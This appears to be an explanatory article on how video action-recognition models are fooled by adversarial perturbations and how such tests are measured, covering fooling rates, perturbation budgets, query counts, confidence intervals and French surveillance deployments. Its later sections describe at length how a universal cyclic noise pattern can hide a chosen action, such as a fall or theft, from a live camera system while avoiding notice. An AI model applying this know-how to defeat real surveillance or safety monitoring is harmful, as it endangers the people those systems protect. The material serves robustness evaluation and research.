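# Measuring how easily video recognition models can be fooled, and what the results mean for safety-critical use

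## Video recognition and why it is tested against attack

A video recognition model is a program that labels what happens in a video, with labels such as "playing violin" or "shaking hands". These models help to sort and search online video. Researchers and public bodies have also proposed them, and in some places use them, for tasks in which a wrong label can hurt someone, such as monitoring security cameras, detecting that an elderly person has fallen, or working out what a pedestrian is doing. Most current models are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Someone can make a neural network give a wrong answer by deliberately altering its input, often too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they measure a model's weakness to such inputs by attacking it themselves and counting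 how often the attack works. How to interpret that count depends on how the model processes video, which footage the testers used and what they let the attacker do.

### From a video to one label

A video recognition model rarely processes every frame. The surrounding software decodes the file, selects frames to form one or more short clips, and resizes and crops them to the size the network expects. For each clip, the network gives every label a raw score. The standard softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people usually treat the largest as the model's confidence. If there are several clips, the software combines their scores, most often by averaging, and returns the label with the highest combined score. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) builds a common test framework around this sequence.

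Averaging a network's scores over several clips of a video can make it much more accurate. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, trained a network called C3D on 1.1 million sports videos. Given a single 16-frame clip, it ranked the correct label first 44.9% of the time. Averaging its scores over 10 clips drawn at random from each video raised this to 60.0%. Later, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, averaged scores over 30 "views" of each video, taking three square crops from each of 10 evenly spaced clips.

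Models also differ in their temporal stride, the gap between the frames they read. At a stride of 16, a model reads about two of the 30 frames in each second of ordinary video.

### The models and the footage

The tests use a few recurring model designs, which differ mainly in how they handle time. C3D slides small filters over height, width and time at once, so a filter can respond to movement as well as appearance. *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) describes the temporal segment network (TSN), which divides a video into equal segments, processes one short snippet from each and combines the results. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose this approach because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and 64 frames in a row cover only a small part of a 10-second video.

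TSN has trouble with the order of frames, which a model needs to tell opening a box from closing it. *TSM* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2018) added a temporal shift module (TSM), which moves part of each frame's internal features to the frames before and after it with almost no extra computation. SlowFast runs two networks side by side. One uses a few frames to identify what is in the scene, and a lighter one typically uses eight times as many frames to detect motion. Video transformers cut each frame into small patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others, in the same frame and in other frames. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced the TimeSformer, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

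Three public datasets supply much of the test footage. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains amateur clips from YouTube, and about half of its labels are sports. *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues) contains mostly film clips. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) built *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* to be large enough to train deep networks from scratch, taking one clip of about 10 seconds from each of some 300,000 YouTube videos. The last two columns of the table give Lin and colleagues' measurements of clean accuracy, the share of unaltered videos that a model labels correctly.

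| Dataset | Labels | Clips | Main source | TSN | TSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | YouTube | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,849 | Films | 64.7% | 73.5% |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | YouTube | 70.6% | 74.1% |

These collections show people doing things like applying lipstick, mowing lawns and playing the cello. They were not built to represent scenes in which safety is at stake. HMDB-51 does have the labels "fall on the floor", "punch" and "shoot gun", but a fall in a film is very different from a fall in a care home at night, recorded by a camera in the corner of the ceiling.

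Kay and colleagues point out that one Kinetics clip can show somebody texting while driving a car. Both are Kinetics actions, but the clip will probably have only one of the two labels, so a model can be marked wrong for an answer that a viewer would accept.

Frame order also matters less in this footage than it might elsewhere. TSM beats TSN by 3.5 points on Kinetics. On Something-Something V1, which Lin and colleagues class as depending more on time, the gap is 26.8 points (47.3% against 20.5%). A model can therefore do well on the everyday datasets while mostly ignoring frame order. Good results on them seem a poor guide to a task like fall detection, where a person going down and a person getting up may share most of their frames.

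### Where a wrong label matters

France has used software of this general kind. A law of May 2023, written for the Paris Olympics, created an experiment in which software searches live camera feeds for situations the authorities define in advance, such as an intrusion, an abandoned object or a crowd movement. The software alerts a human operator, and only the operator may decide what happens next. According to the Sénat, the users were the Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026), a law of 18 August 2026 extended the experiment to the end of 2030 and opened it to certain exposed buildings.

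The official evaluation, available on the government site Vie publique, found the software's performance broadly satisfactory for intrusions, traffic and crowd density, uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very unsatisfactory for fires and for people on the ground after a fall. The users all praised the technology, but the Sénat thought the results were too limited to justify either keeping or dropping it.

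According to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, defended the software in May 2026 as only an aid for operators who watch many screens and need an alert when something abnormal happens. That defence is fair but incomplete, because an operator who depends on alerts to know where to look will probably not be looking when the software fails to send one.

A French bill would let shopkeepers use software that infers theft from people's gestures and alerts the manager. The rapporteur's text for the Assemblée nationale presents the bill as a chance to assess the technology's value, under safeguards borrowed from the Olympic law. By February 2026 the deputies had passed the bill, but the Senate had not yet examined it. Some shops were already using such software, according to Phonandroid's *L'IA pourrait vous surveiller dans les magasins*, although the French data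 protection authority considers it contrary to European privacy law.

The evidence for driving, elderly care and medicine is weaker. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) lists self-driving cars and fall detection in care homes among the uses of video classification, and Plinskiy and colleagues list content moderation and medical video analysis. These lists explain why the researchers care, but they are much weaker evidence than a record of who ran which system and how well it performed. The French software's grade for spotting abandoned objects also can't be converted into a score on Kinetics-400, because the software may work quite differently from a model that chooses among 400 actions.

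The French grades describe ordinary operation. A test against attack measures whether a person can cause an error on a video that the model would otherwise have got right.

### How a small change flips a label

*Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023) defines an adversarial example as an input maliciously crafted to make a classifier give a wrong output. Attackers usually also keep the change, or perturbation, small so that people do not notice it.

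A toy calculation shows how a change too small to see can flip a model's label. A C3D clip has 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 602,112 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a model far simpler than C3D computes a weighted sum of those numbers, every weight is either plus or minus 0.00001, and "fall" scores higher than "sit down" by a margin of 5. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every number by one step out of 255 in the direction that lowers the margin. Each move has a tiny effect, but together they lower the margin by 602,112 × 0.00001, or about 6.02. The margin becomes about −1.02, and the label changes to "sit down". Random noise of the same size typically shifts the margin by only about 0.008, because the individual changes mostly cancel out.

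For inputs close to a given video, an attacker can approximate a real network as a weighted sum. The attacker computes the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error grows as each input number increases, and changes the video by a small step in the direction of the gradient's signs. The attacker then recomputes the gradient and steps again, keeping the total change under a fixed limit.

This is also why clean accuracy cannot reveal the weakness. Clean accuracy is an average over videos that people filmed for other reasons, and nothing in such footage lines up hundreds of thousands of tiny changes against one particular model. An attacker searches for exactly that alignment, with the finished model in view. In the tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, the model with the best clean accuracy, about 87%, labelled only about 27% of videos correctly under attack, averaged over the attacks they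 ran. (Noise, blur and compression that nobody designed to fool the model are a separate problem, with benchmarks of their own.)

### What the attacker knows, wants and can touch

Researchers call their stated assumptions about the attacker a threat model. Some papers, including the one by Wei and colleagues, also use the term for the model under attack.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and also has its training data. A black-box attacker can only submit videos and see the output, like any customer of a commercial cloud service. The difficulty of a black-box attack depends heavily on how much the output includes. Wei and colleagues let their attacker see the top label and its confidence score, so if the score drops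 from 0.90 to 0.88 after a change, the attacker learns that the change helped. If a service returns only the label, the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the label flips.

The attacker's aim also affects the difficulty. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so on Kinetics-400 any of 399 labels will do. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, chosen beforehand. A burglar who wants a camera system to miss a break-in needs only an untargeted attack. Li and colleagues, however, use "target class" for the actions that the attacker wants the system to miss, and any wrong label will do for those. They also require the system to keep labelling all other actions correctly, so that nobody becomes suspicious.

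Finally, the attacker needs a way to deliver the change to the model. Somebody who uploads a video to a website controls the whole file. For a security camera, Li and colleagues assume that an intruder intercepts the stream or has planted malicious software that edits it. An attacker can instead alter the scene itself, for instance with patterned clothing, but the pattern then has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and the attacker cannot set individual pixels. Li, Wei, Plinskiy and their respective colleagues all alter digital frames, so their results apply directly to uploaded files and hijacked streams, but much less directly to patterned clothing worn in front of a camera.

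### What time adds

Video gives an attacker more numbers to alter than a single image does. In the toy model, one frame holds 37,632 numbers, and moving each by one step shifts the margin by less than 0.4, so the attacker would need to alter 14 frames to flip the label. Extra frames make the attack easier for a white-box attacker, but a black-box attacker must find out by trial whether to raise or lower each number, so more frames require more queries (calls to the model). Wei and colleagues treat the number of queries as the main obstacle to testing video models with black-box attacks.

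Frame sampling can work against either attacker, because changing a frame that the model skips has no effect. In one SlowFast configuration, the slow network reads 4 frames out of a stretch of 64 and the fast one reads 32, so at least half of the frames in that stretch are not used for that clip. A tester who computes the attack directly on the sampled frames removes this obstacle. A real attacker would have to guess which frames are sampled or alter all of them, and on a live stream would not know where each clip begins.

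Averaging scores across clips also affects the result, because a change tuned to one clip may have to outweigh nine others that it fits badly. Plinskiy and colleagues list clip length, stride, cropping and the rule for combining clips among the choices that can affect a robustness result as much as the model does. Two laboratories could attack the same network with the same method and report different fooling rates (the share of attacked videos on which the attack succeeds) because one scored a single clip and the other averaged 30 views.

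## How fooling rate, queries and perturbation are measured

A test of a video model usually reports three numbers: how often the attack worked, how much it changed the videos and how many times it called the model. None has a single agreed definition, so the same number in two papers can mean different things.

### Fooling rate and its denominator

The fooling rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of counted videos on which the attack succeeded. A high rate means that the attack worked well against this model under the rules of the test. A low rate can mean that the model was hard to fool or that the attack was poor, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

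Researchers disagree about which videos to count when calculating the fooling rate. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 videos correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 60 of those 80. Dividing by the 80 gives a fooling rate of 75%, and dividing by all 100 gives 60%. Counting every video that ends up with a wrong label, including the 20 that the model got wrong before the attack, gives 80 out of 100, or 80%.

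Plinskiy and colleagues calculate the fooling rate as a share of correctly labelled videos, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does the same for images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all the images instead. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that some papers count any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only on videos that the models already label correctly, which makes the two denominators the same. But if all four of their models had to label a video correctly for it to be included, the sample leans towards clear, easy videos, whose labels are probably harder to change.

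Robust accuracy, the share of all videos that the model labels correctly after the attack, follows from the fooling rate under two conditions. Every wrong label must count as a success, and the denominator must be the correctly labelled videos. Then:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − fooling rate)

In the example, 80% × (1 − 0.75) = 20%. Plinskiy and colleagues' published averages for the ActionCLIP model also fit the formula, since 66.91% × (1 − 0.7238) = 18.48%. For a targeted attack, the formula overstates robust accuracy if only the chosen label counts as a success, because a video pushed to a different wrong label is recorded as a failed attack even though the model misclassified it.

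The two measures can also rank models differently. Model A has a clean accuracy of 90% and a fooling rate of 60%, so its robust accuracy is 36%. Model B has a clean accuracy of 60% and a fooling rate of 45%, so its robust accuracy is 33%. B loses a smaller share of its correct answers, but A still gives more correct answers under attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) argues for the fooling rate because robust accuracy partly reflects how accurate a model was before the attack. That is a good reason to use the fooling rate when studying resistance to attack, but robust accuracy probably matters more to somebody choosing a model to install.

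### The size of the change

Many tests set a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the most that the attack may change any single colour value. Plinskiy and colleagues let their white-box attacks change each value by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, a budget written as 8/255. The larger the budget an attack needs to fool a model, the more robust the model is, at least against that attack.

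Other papers report the mean absolute perturbation (MAP):

MAP = sum of the absolute changes to all colour values ÷ number of colour values in the video

The largest change and the MAP can differ widely for the same video. If an attack changes every value by 8 levels inside a patch of 65 by 65 pixels, on four frames of a 16-frame clip of 112 by 112 pixels, the patches cover 4 × 65 × 65 = 16,900 of the clip's 16 × 112 × 112 = 200,704 pixel positions, or about 8.4%. The largest change is 8, but the MAP is 8 × 0.084, or about 0.67. The patch size in this example comes from AstFocus, Wei and colleagues' attack, which alters only selected regions of selected frames.

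A different attack could change two thirds of all the values in the clip by one level each. Its MAP would also be about 0.67, and its largest change would be 1. A viewer would almost certainly miss this change, whereas a patch of noise 8 levels strong might be visible against a plain wall. A low MAP can mean a faint change across most of the clip or a much stronger one in a small area.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, separate the two cases by reporting a second number, the average change over the altered region only, which would be 8 in the patch example. They also report sparsity, the share of pixels the attack leaves unchanged, which would be about 92%.

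The choice of measure can decide which model looks robust. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 defended image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and limited the attacks in four ways. One classifier, trained to resist attacks with a cap on the largest change, ranked first under that cap. It ranked 14th when the limit applied to the sum of the changes (MAP without the division), 13th when it applied to the number of altered pixels, and 16th when it applied to the square root of the summed squares. These are image models, but nothing about video suggests that the choice of measure would matter less.

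### Whether a viewer would notice

Neither the largest change nor the MAP takes account of what is in the picture, and noise that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in foliage. Some papers add measures that try to approximate human vision:

- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of the original and altered frames. A score of 1 means that the frames are identical.
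- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both frames through a neural network and measures how far apart their internal features are. Identical frames score 0.
- VMAF (video multimethod assessment fusion), which Netflix developed to judge video quality, combines several measurements into a score from 0 to 100, using weights fitted to viewers' ratings.

Researchers have compared all three measures with human judgements, but mainly for ordinary damage such as compression and blur. An attacker shapes noise to affect a neural network, so a score calibrated on compressed films may not predict how visible that noise is. Another weakness of LPIPS is that it relies on a neural network itself. A measure is no longer an independent check if the attacker designed the perturbation to score well on it.

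SSIM and LPIPS normally compare each frame with the matching original frame, so noise that changes from frame to frame can score well on each one and still flicker when the video plays.

Plinskiy and colleagues report all three measures but no test with viewers. Wei and colleagues also report no viewer test, and they call their perturbations imperceptible based on example frames, each with an SSIM and a blur score. Their evidence may show that one attack distorts the picture less than another, but it is weak evidence that a person watching the video would notice nothing.

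The measures don't always agree with one another. In the averages Plinskiy and colleagues give for 19 models, the altered videos score best on SSIM for MViTv2, on LPIPS for ONE-PEACE and on VMAF for UniFormer.

### Counting queries, and what to do with failures

Queries take a black-box attacker time and often cost money, and a long run of near-identical videos might alert whoever operates the service. An attack is therefore more efficient if it needs fewer queries. A model that takes many queries to fool has some protection, but it can still be fooled.

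White-box papers sometimes define a query differently from black-box papers. Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the network as a query. These counts are not comparable with black-box counts, because a backward pass yields the whole gradient, which no single black-box call can do.

Most black-box tests set a query budget and record a failure if the attack reaches it without fooling the model. The tester then has to decide how to count failures in the average number of queries. Suppose an attack fools the model on 60 of 100 videos, using 4,000 queries on average, and fails on the other 40 at a limit of 15,000. The mean is 4,000 queries if the tester counts only the successes, but (60 × 4,000 + 40 × 15,000) ÷ 100 = 8,400 if the tester includes all the videos.

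Averaging queries over successes alone can make a better attack look worse. A second attack might fool the same 60 videos with the same number of queries, and also fool 30 of the remaining 40 after 10,000 queries each. Its mean over successes rises to 6,000, although it fools more videos. Its mean over all the videos is 6,900, compared with 8,400 for the first attack, which correctly ranks the second attack as better.

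Wei and colleagues average queries over all test videos because failed attacks also use queries, and say that earlier papers counted only successes. They also average MAP over all videos, since a failed attack changes the video too. Their convention is better, but it makes the result depend on the query limit. If the 40 failed attacks in the example had continued unsuccessfully to a limit of 30,000 queries, the mean would have been 14,400 instead of 8,400, for the same attack on the same model. Wei and colleagues allow 15,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones, so part of any gap between their two averages comes from the different limits.

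The median query count is less sensitive to the query limit. If the attack succeeds on more than half of the videos, the median over all videos falls among the successes, so raising the limit doesn't change it. But the median doesn't show how the attack performed on the hardest videos.

### Why the three numbers belong together

An attacker can often improve one of the measures by giving up some of another. Wei, Chen and colleagues show this in tests on 30 UCF-101 videos with C3D as the tested model. They varied how much of each frame the attack could alter, starting with the regions that stand out most:

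| Share of frame open to change | Fooling rate | Median queries | MAP, whole video | MAP, altered region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 16,085 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| 60% | 100% | 14,125 | 3.22 | 5.76 |
| 20% | 90% | 8,770 | 1.59 | 8.72 |

The attack in the bottom row is easily the best by queries and whole-video MAP, but it failed on three of the 30 videos and altered the parts of the picture it changed more than twice as strongly. Wei, Chen and colleagues chose the 60% setting as a compromise.

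A fooling rate also means little without the query budget. In their targeted tests, the same researchers fooled C3D on every UCF-101 video, using a median of 167,217 queries. When Wei and colleagues later ran the attack with a limit of 30,000, they reported only that it exceeded the limit and gave no fooling rate. Readers who saw only the 100% rate would expect the attack to fool almost any model, while those who saw only the later paper might think it useless.

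### Curves instead of single points

Fixing a budget makes fooling rates comparable, but the choice of budget is partly arbitrary. Testers can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting a curve over many. For each video, they find the smallest change that flips the label. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of videos that the model labels correctly and whose smallest label-flipping change is larger than ε. The robust accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as the budget grows, while the fooling rate rises.

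Two models' curves of robust accuracy against perturbation budget can cross, so which model looks more robust can depend on the budget tested. For example, one model might have a robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 2 levels and 20% at 8 levels, while another has 50% and 30%.

Scionis and colleagues found many such reversals among image classifiers. They ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models at a range of budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places when the budget limited the square root of the summed squared changes. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, all 10 models moved by at least two places when the budget limited the largest single change. With that kind of limit, however, they observed only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the usual test budget, so most of those moves presumably happen at small budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images still largely determines the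 order. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) likewise concludes that the choice of threshold can heavily bias a comparison made at only one, and that a suitable threshold depends on the data.

Plotting fooling rate against budget also helps when papers use different criteria. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that results can't be meaningfully compared when some papers report the success rate at a fixed budget and others report the median perturbation size. Both can be read off the curve. The success rate is the curve's height at the chosen budget, and the median perturbation size is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%, provided that the median covers all the attacked videos.

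The same approach works for queries. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) plots attack success against the number of queries for image models. For video, this would remove most of the problem with failed attacks, because the curve shows the share of videos fooled within 1,000 queries, within 5,000, and so on. Readers could then compare two tests with different query limits, up to the lower limit.

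A curve can also reveal a faulty test. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the fooling rate never falls as the budget grows, since an attacker with a larger budget can always use less of it. With no limit on the change, the rate should reach 100%, so if a curve levels off at 70% however large the budget, the attack is broken. At a budget of half the full colour range, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

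### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that a small change can fool the model on that video, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would. The measured fooling rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image models, warns that a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is.

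The choice of attacks can substantially change a model's measured robustness. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which left one ImageNet classifier with a robust accuracy of 20.3%. Scionis and colleagues attacked the same classifier with a different combination of methods, under the same limit on perturbation size, and reduced its robust accuracy to 15.5%. On most of the models they tested, the two sets of attacks gave much closer results.

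More effort can only lower the estimate if the tester keeps the best result found for each video. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the fooling rate rises. If it does, the attack had not finished. They note that white-box attacks on images with a budget of 8 out of 255 generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, but that it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries. A black-box test that stops at 15,000 queries may well therefore stop too early for some videos. Such a limit is reasonable for studying an attacker with limited access, but it makes the test a poor measure of the model's robustness.

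Running several attacks also helps, if the tester combines their results for each video. Suppose one attack fools videos 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools videos 41 to 90. Reporting either attack alone gives 50%, although an attacker who tries both will fool 90%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each example before averaging, and shows that the usual practice of reporting only the strongest attack can in principle miss almost all of the true error rate. Carlini and colleagues make the same recommendation, but say that in practice the strongest attack often comes very close to the combined figure. Plinskiy and colleagues summarise each model by its average over attacks, which makes the model look more robust than the strongest attack or the combined figure would.

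A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness by showing that no change below a certain size flips a given label. According to Carlini and colleagues, these methods often apply only to networks designed for the purpose, and each proof covers only the specific examples it was made for. *RobustBench* measures only upper bounds, which it describes as typically much tighter.

### How much the number of videos matters

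Black-box attacks on video are slow, so the test samples are small. Wei and colleagues used 50 videos from HMDB-51, 100 from UCF-101 and 400 from Kinetics-400. A different random sample would have given a somewhat different fooling rate, and a confidence interval shows roughly how different.

The textbook 95% interval for a fooling rate p measured on n videos is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). If an attack fools 80 of 100 videos, the interval is 80% ± 7.8 points. The formula is unreliable when p is near 0% or 100%. If an attack fools 50 of 50 videos, the formula gives 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain to fool the next video.

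The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 80 out of 100, the middle is (0.80 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384, or 78.9%, and the interval extends 7.8 points to either side. Applied to the three sample sizes above, the formula gives:

| Result | Fooling rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
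| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

With 50 videos, a difference of 10 points between two models could easily be luck.

This interval covers only the choice of videos. Many attacks also use random numbers, so a second run on the same videos can give a different result, and some papers report only that variation. In one test on 20 videos, Wei and colleagues repeated an attack that alters the whole clip and reported a fooling rate of 73.3% ± 2.9, where the margin describes how much the runs differed. By comparison, the Wilson interval for a test that fools 15 of 20 videos is much wider, from 53% to 89%. Neither margin accounts for the possibility that a stronger attack would fool more videos, so the interval gives only a minimum for the worst-case fooling rate. A test that fools 80 of 100 videos is good evidence that an attacker can fool at least about 71% of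 similar footage, but a better attack could exceed 87%, the interval's upper end.

When two models are tested on the same videos, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. It is better to compare them on the videos where their outcomes differ. Suppose an attack fools model A on 80 of 100 videos and model B on 70. If 12 videos fool only A and 2 fool only B, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because a fair coin would split 14 tosses at least that unevenly about 1% of the time. If 25 fool only A and 15 fool only B, a fair coin would split the 40 tosses at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so testers need the result for each video, which the software of Plinskiy and colleagues records.

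## Attacks on live camera streams

An attacker on a live camera stream has to alter each frame before knowing what the next ones will show, whereas someone who uploads a video file can study all of it first. Li and colleagues took up this problem in 2018, with surveillance, smart vehicles and elderly care in mind. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2019), by Li, Neupane and colleagues, gives the fuller account of their tests.

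Li and colleagues attacked C3D, which reads 16 frames at a time, and assumed that the attacker knew the network fully and controlled the stream. These are generous assumptions, and an intruder with that much control could seemingly just play old footage instead. Li and colleagues reply that the intruder doesn't know when or where an elderly person will fall, so he would have to replace the footage from every camera for long periods, with the right people and weather in it, and somebody might notice. This is a good argument for a busy care home but a weaker one for a storeroom at night, where yesterday's footage looks much like today's.

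### Why a stream is harder to attack than a file

The attacker doesn't have the video in advance, and computing a new perturbation for each frame takes time. At 25 frames a second and 100 gradient calculations per frame, the attacker would need 2,500 calculations a second. Query-based attacks can be even slower. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) describes an attack on recorded sports videos that made one model estimate people's poses incorrectly, which caused a second model to misclassify their actions. Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the attack could use up to 902 queries per frame, or 22,550 a second at 25 frames a second. Li and colleagues avoid calculating a perturbation for each frame by computing a universal perturbation beforehand and adding it to whatever the camera films.

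A universal perturbation disrupts the recognition of every action, which may give the attack away. An operator would wonder why the model had suddenly started labelling ordinary customers' actions as rare ones. The attacker can't limit the perturbation to a theft without knowing when the theft will happen.

The attacker also doesn't know where each clip begins, so noise computed for a clip's first frame may land on its ninth. Even knowing where the first clip begins may not help, because many systems move a 16-frame window forward by fewer than 16 frames at a time. With a step of eight, every second clip begins halfway through the attacker's 16-frame pattern.

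Li and colleagues tested how much a frame's position in a clip affects the noise that an attack adds to it. They ran a standard attack on the same UCF-101 videos with the clips starting at different frames, so that the same frame appeared in different positions. The noise added to a frame in the fifth position had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the noise added to the same frame in the ninth, where 1 would mean the same pattern apart from its strength.

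### A repeating pattern aimed at one action

Li and colleagues train a second neural network, called a generator, to produce 16 frames of noise. They add the noise to training clips, run C3D on the result and adjust the generator to reduce a penalty. If q is the score that C3D gives to a clip's correct label, then:

penalty = λ × (sum of −log(1 − q) over target clips) + (sum of −log q over all other clips)

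The target clips show the one action the attacker wants to hide. A target clip adds 2.30 to its sum when q = 0.9, but only 0.11 when q = 0.1. These values are reversed for the other clips, so the generator learns to hide the target action and leave the rest alone. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the target and less on avoiding notice.

The attack computes the penalty for all 16 cyclic shifts of the noise pattern because the attacker does not know where each clip begins. A shift of one frame moves the noise at one end of the pattern to the other end. If the attacker repeats the pattern without a break, any 16 consecutive frames contain one of these shifts, so a pattern that works after every shift works wherever a clip begins. The noise changes no colour value by more than 10 levels out of 255.

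They compared this cyclic pattern with a fixed-start pattern trained with the same penalty but without the shifts. The test footage came from UCF-101 and Jester, a collection of short recordings of people making 27 types of hand gesture. The table's rows for attacked clips show averages over all 16 possible offsets between the pattern and the clip.

| Target action | Perturbation | Target clips mislabelled | Other clips labelled correctly |
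|---|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick (UCF-101) | None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| | Fixed-start | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| | Cyclic | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| | Fixed-start | 52.4% | 82.4% |
| | Cyclic | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| Shaking hands (Jester) | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| | Fixed-start | 57.8% | not stated |
| | Cyclic | 79.0% | unclear |

The paper reports 57.78% both for the last entry and for the fixed-start pattern's success on the target, so one of the two figures may be an error.

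When the pattern and clip started together, the fixed-start pattern made C3D mislabel 84.5% of the lipstick clips, slightly more than the cyclic pattern did. Averaged over all offsets, the fixed-start pattern's rate fell to 68.3%. On one lipstick clip that Li and colleagues examined closely, it worked at only four of the 16 offsets, while the cyclic pattern worked at all of them. A tester who used only aligned clips would greatly overestimate the danger of the fixed-start pattern to a live system.

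They also tried adding the same frame of noise to every frame of the stream, so it doesn't matter where clips begin and end. On UCF-101 this did about as well as the cyclic pattern, with both rates between 83% and 88%, which fits the earlier finding that frame order matters little in such footage. For "shaking hands", whose movement is unlike that of any other gesture, the noise hid only 70.9% of the target clips and caused more errors on the other gestures.

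### Why one success rate isn't enough

The rate for the target action alone can't show whether an attack would attract attention. Li and colleagues also tested a universal perturbation without the part of the penalty that protects other actions. With known clip boundaries, it hid 84.0% of the lipstick clips, but C3D labelled only 45.2% of the clips of other actions correctly.

Out of 1,000 clips of other actions, C3D mislabels about 82 with no attack, 125 under the cyclic pattern and 548 under the plain universal perturbation. When the target is "sliding hand right", the cyclic pattern roughly doubles the errors, from 96 to 190. When the target is "shaking hands", the single-frame pattern raises them from 101 to 452. The paper's main claim is that its most potent perturbations hide over 80% of target activities and leave other activities largely unaffected. This is fair for "apply lipstick",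 slightly overstated for "sliding hand right" and wrong for "shaking hands".

Accuracy on the other actions is also a rough measure of stealth, because it counts all errors equally. A shop's software would set off an alarm if it mistook an honest customer for a thief, but not if it mistook cycling for golf. A better measure would be the number of false alarms per hour, or whether the people watching the screens noticed anything, but Li and colleagues measured neither. They concede that an odd label might alert an operator, for example if the software reported that a baseball player was applying makeup.

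Li and colleagues' target rates include clips that C3D mislabelled before the attack, but removing these makes little difference. For "apply lipstick", the fooling rate among clips that C3D first got right is at least (84.0 − 4.5) ÷ 95.5, or about 83%. The sample size is a bigger concern. The UCF-101 test set has 3,783 videos for 101 actions, or about 37 per action. An 84% rate from 37 independent videos would have a Wilson interval of about 69% to 92%. Li and colleagues report similar results for other UCF-101 target actions but give no figures. The Jester results are more reliable because there are about 550 test videos per gesture.

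### A fooled clip is not yet a missed event

According to Li and colleagues, a system that watches a stream scores every action at each position of a sliding window, smooths these scores over time and then decides what is happening. It therefore doesn't raise an alert based on one clip alone. Li and colleagues' results are for separate clips, so they don't directly show how many events such a system would miss.

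Suppose a fall lasts three seconds and the camera records 25 frames a second. A 16-frame window that moves eight frames at a time fits inside those 75 frames eight times. Suppose also that the attack fools each window with a probability of 84%, independently of the others. If the system raises an alert whenever at least one window is labeled "fall", the attack has to fool all eight, so it hides only 0.84⁸, or about 25%, of falls. To reduce false alarms, the system could instead wait until at least five of the eight windows are labeled "fall", but the attack would then hide more than 99% of falls.

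Overlapping windows share half their frames, so they probably tend to fail together. If all eight windows always had the same outcome, the attack would hide 84% of falls under either rule.

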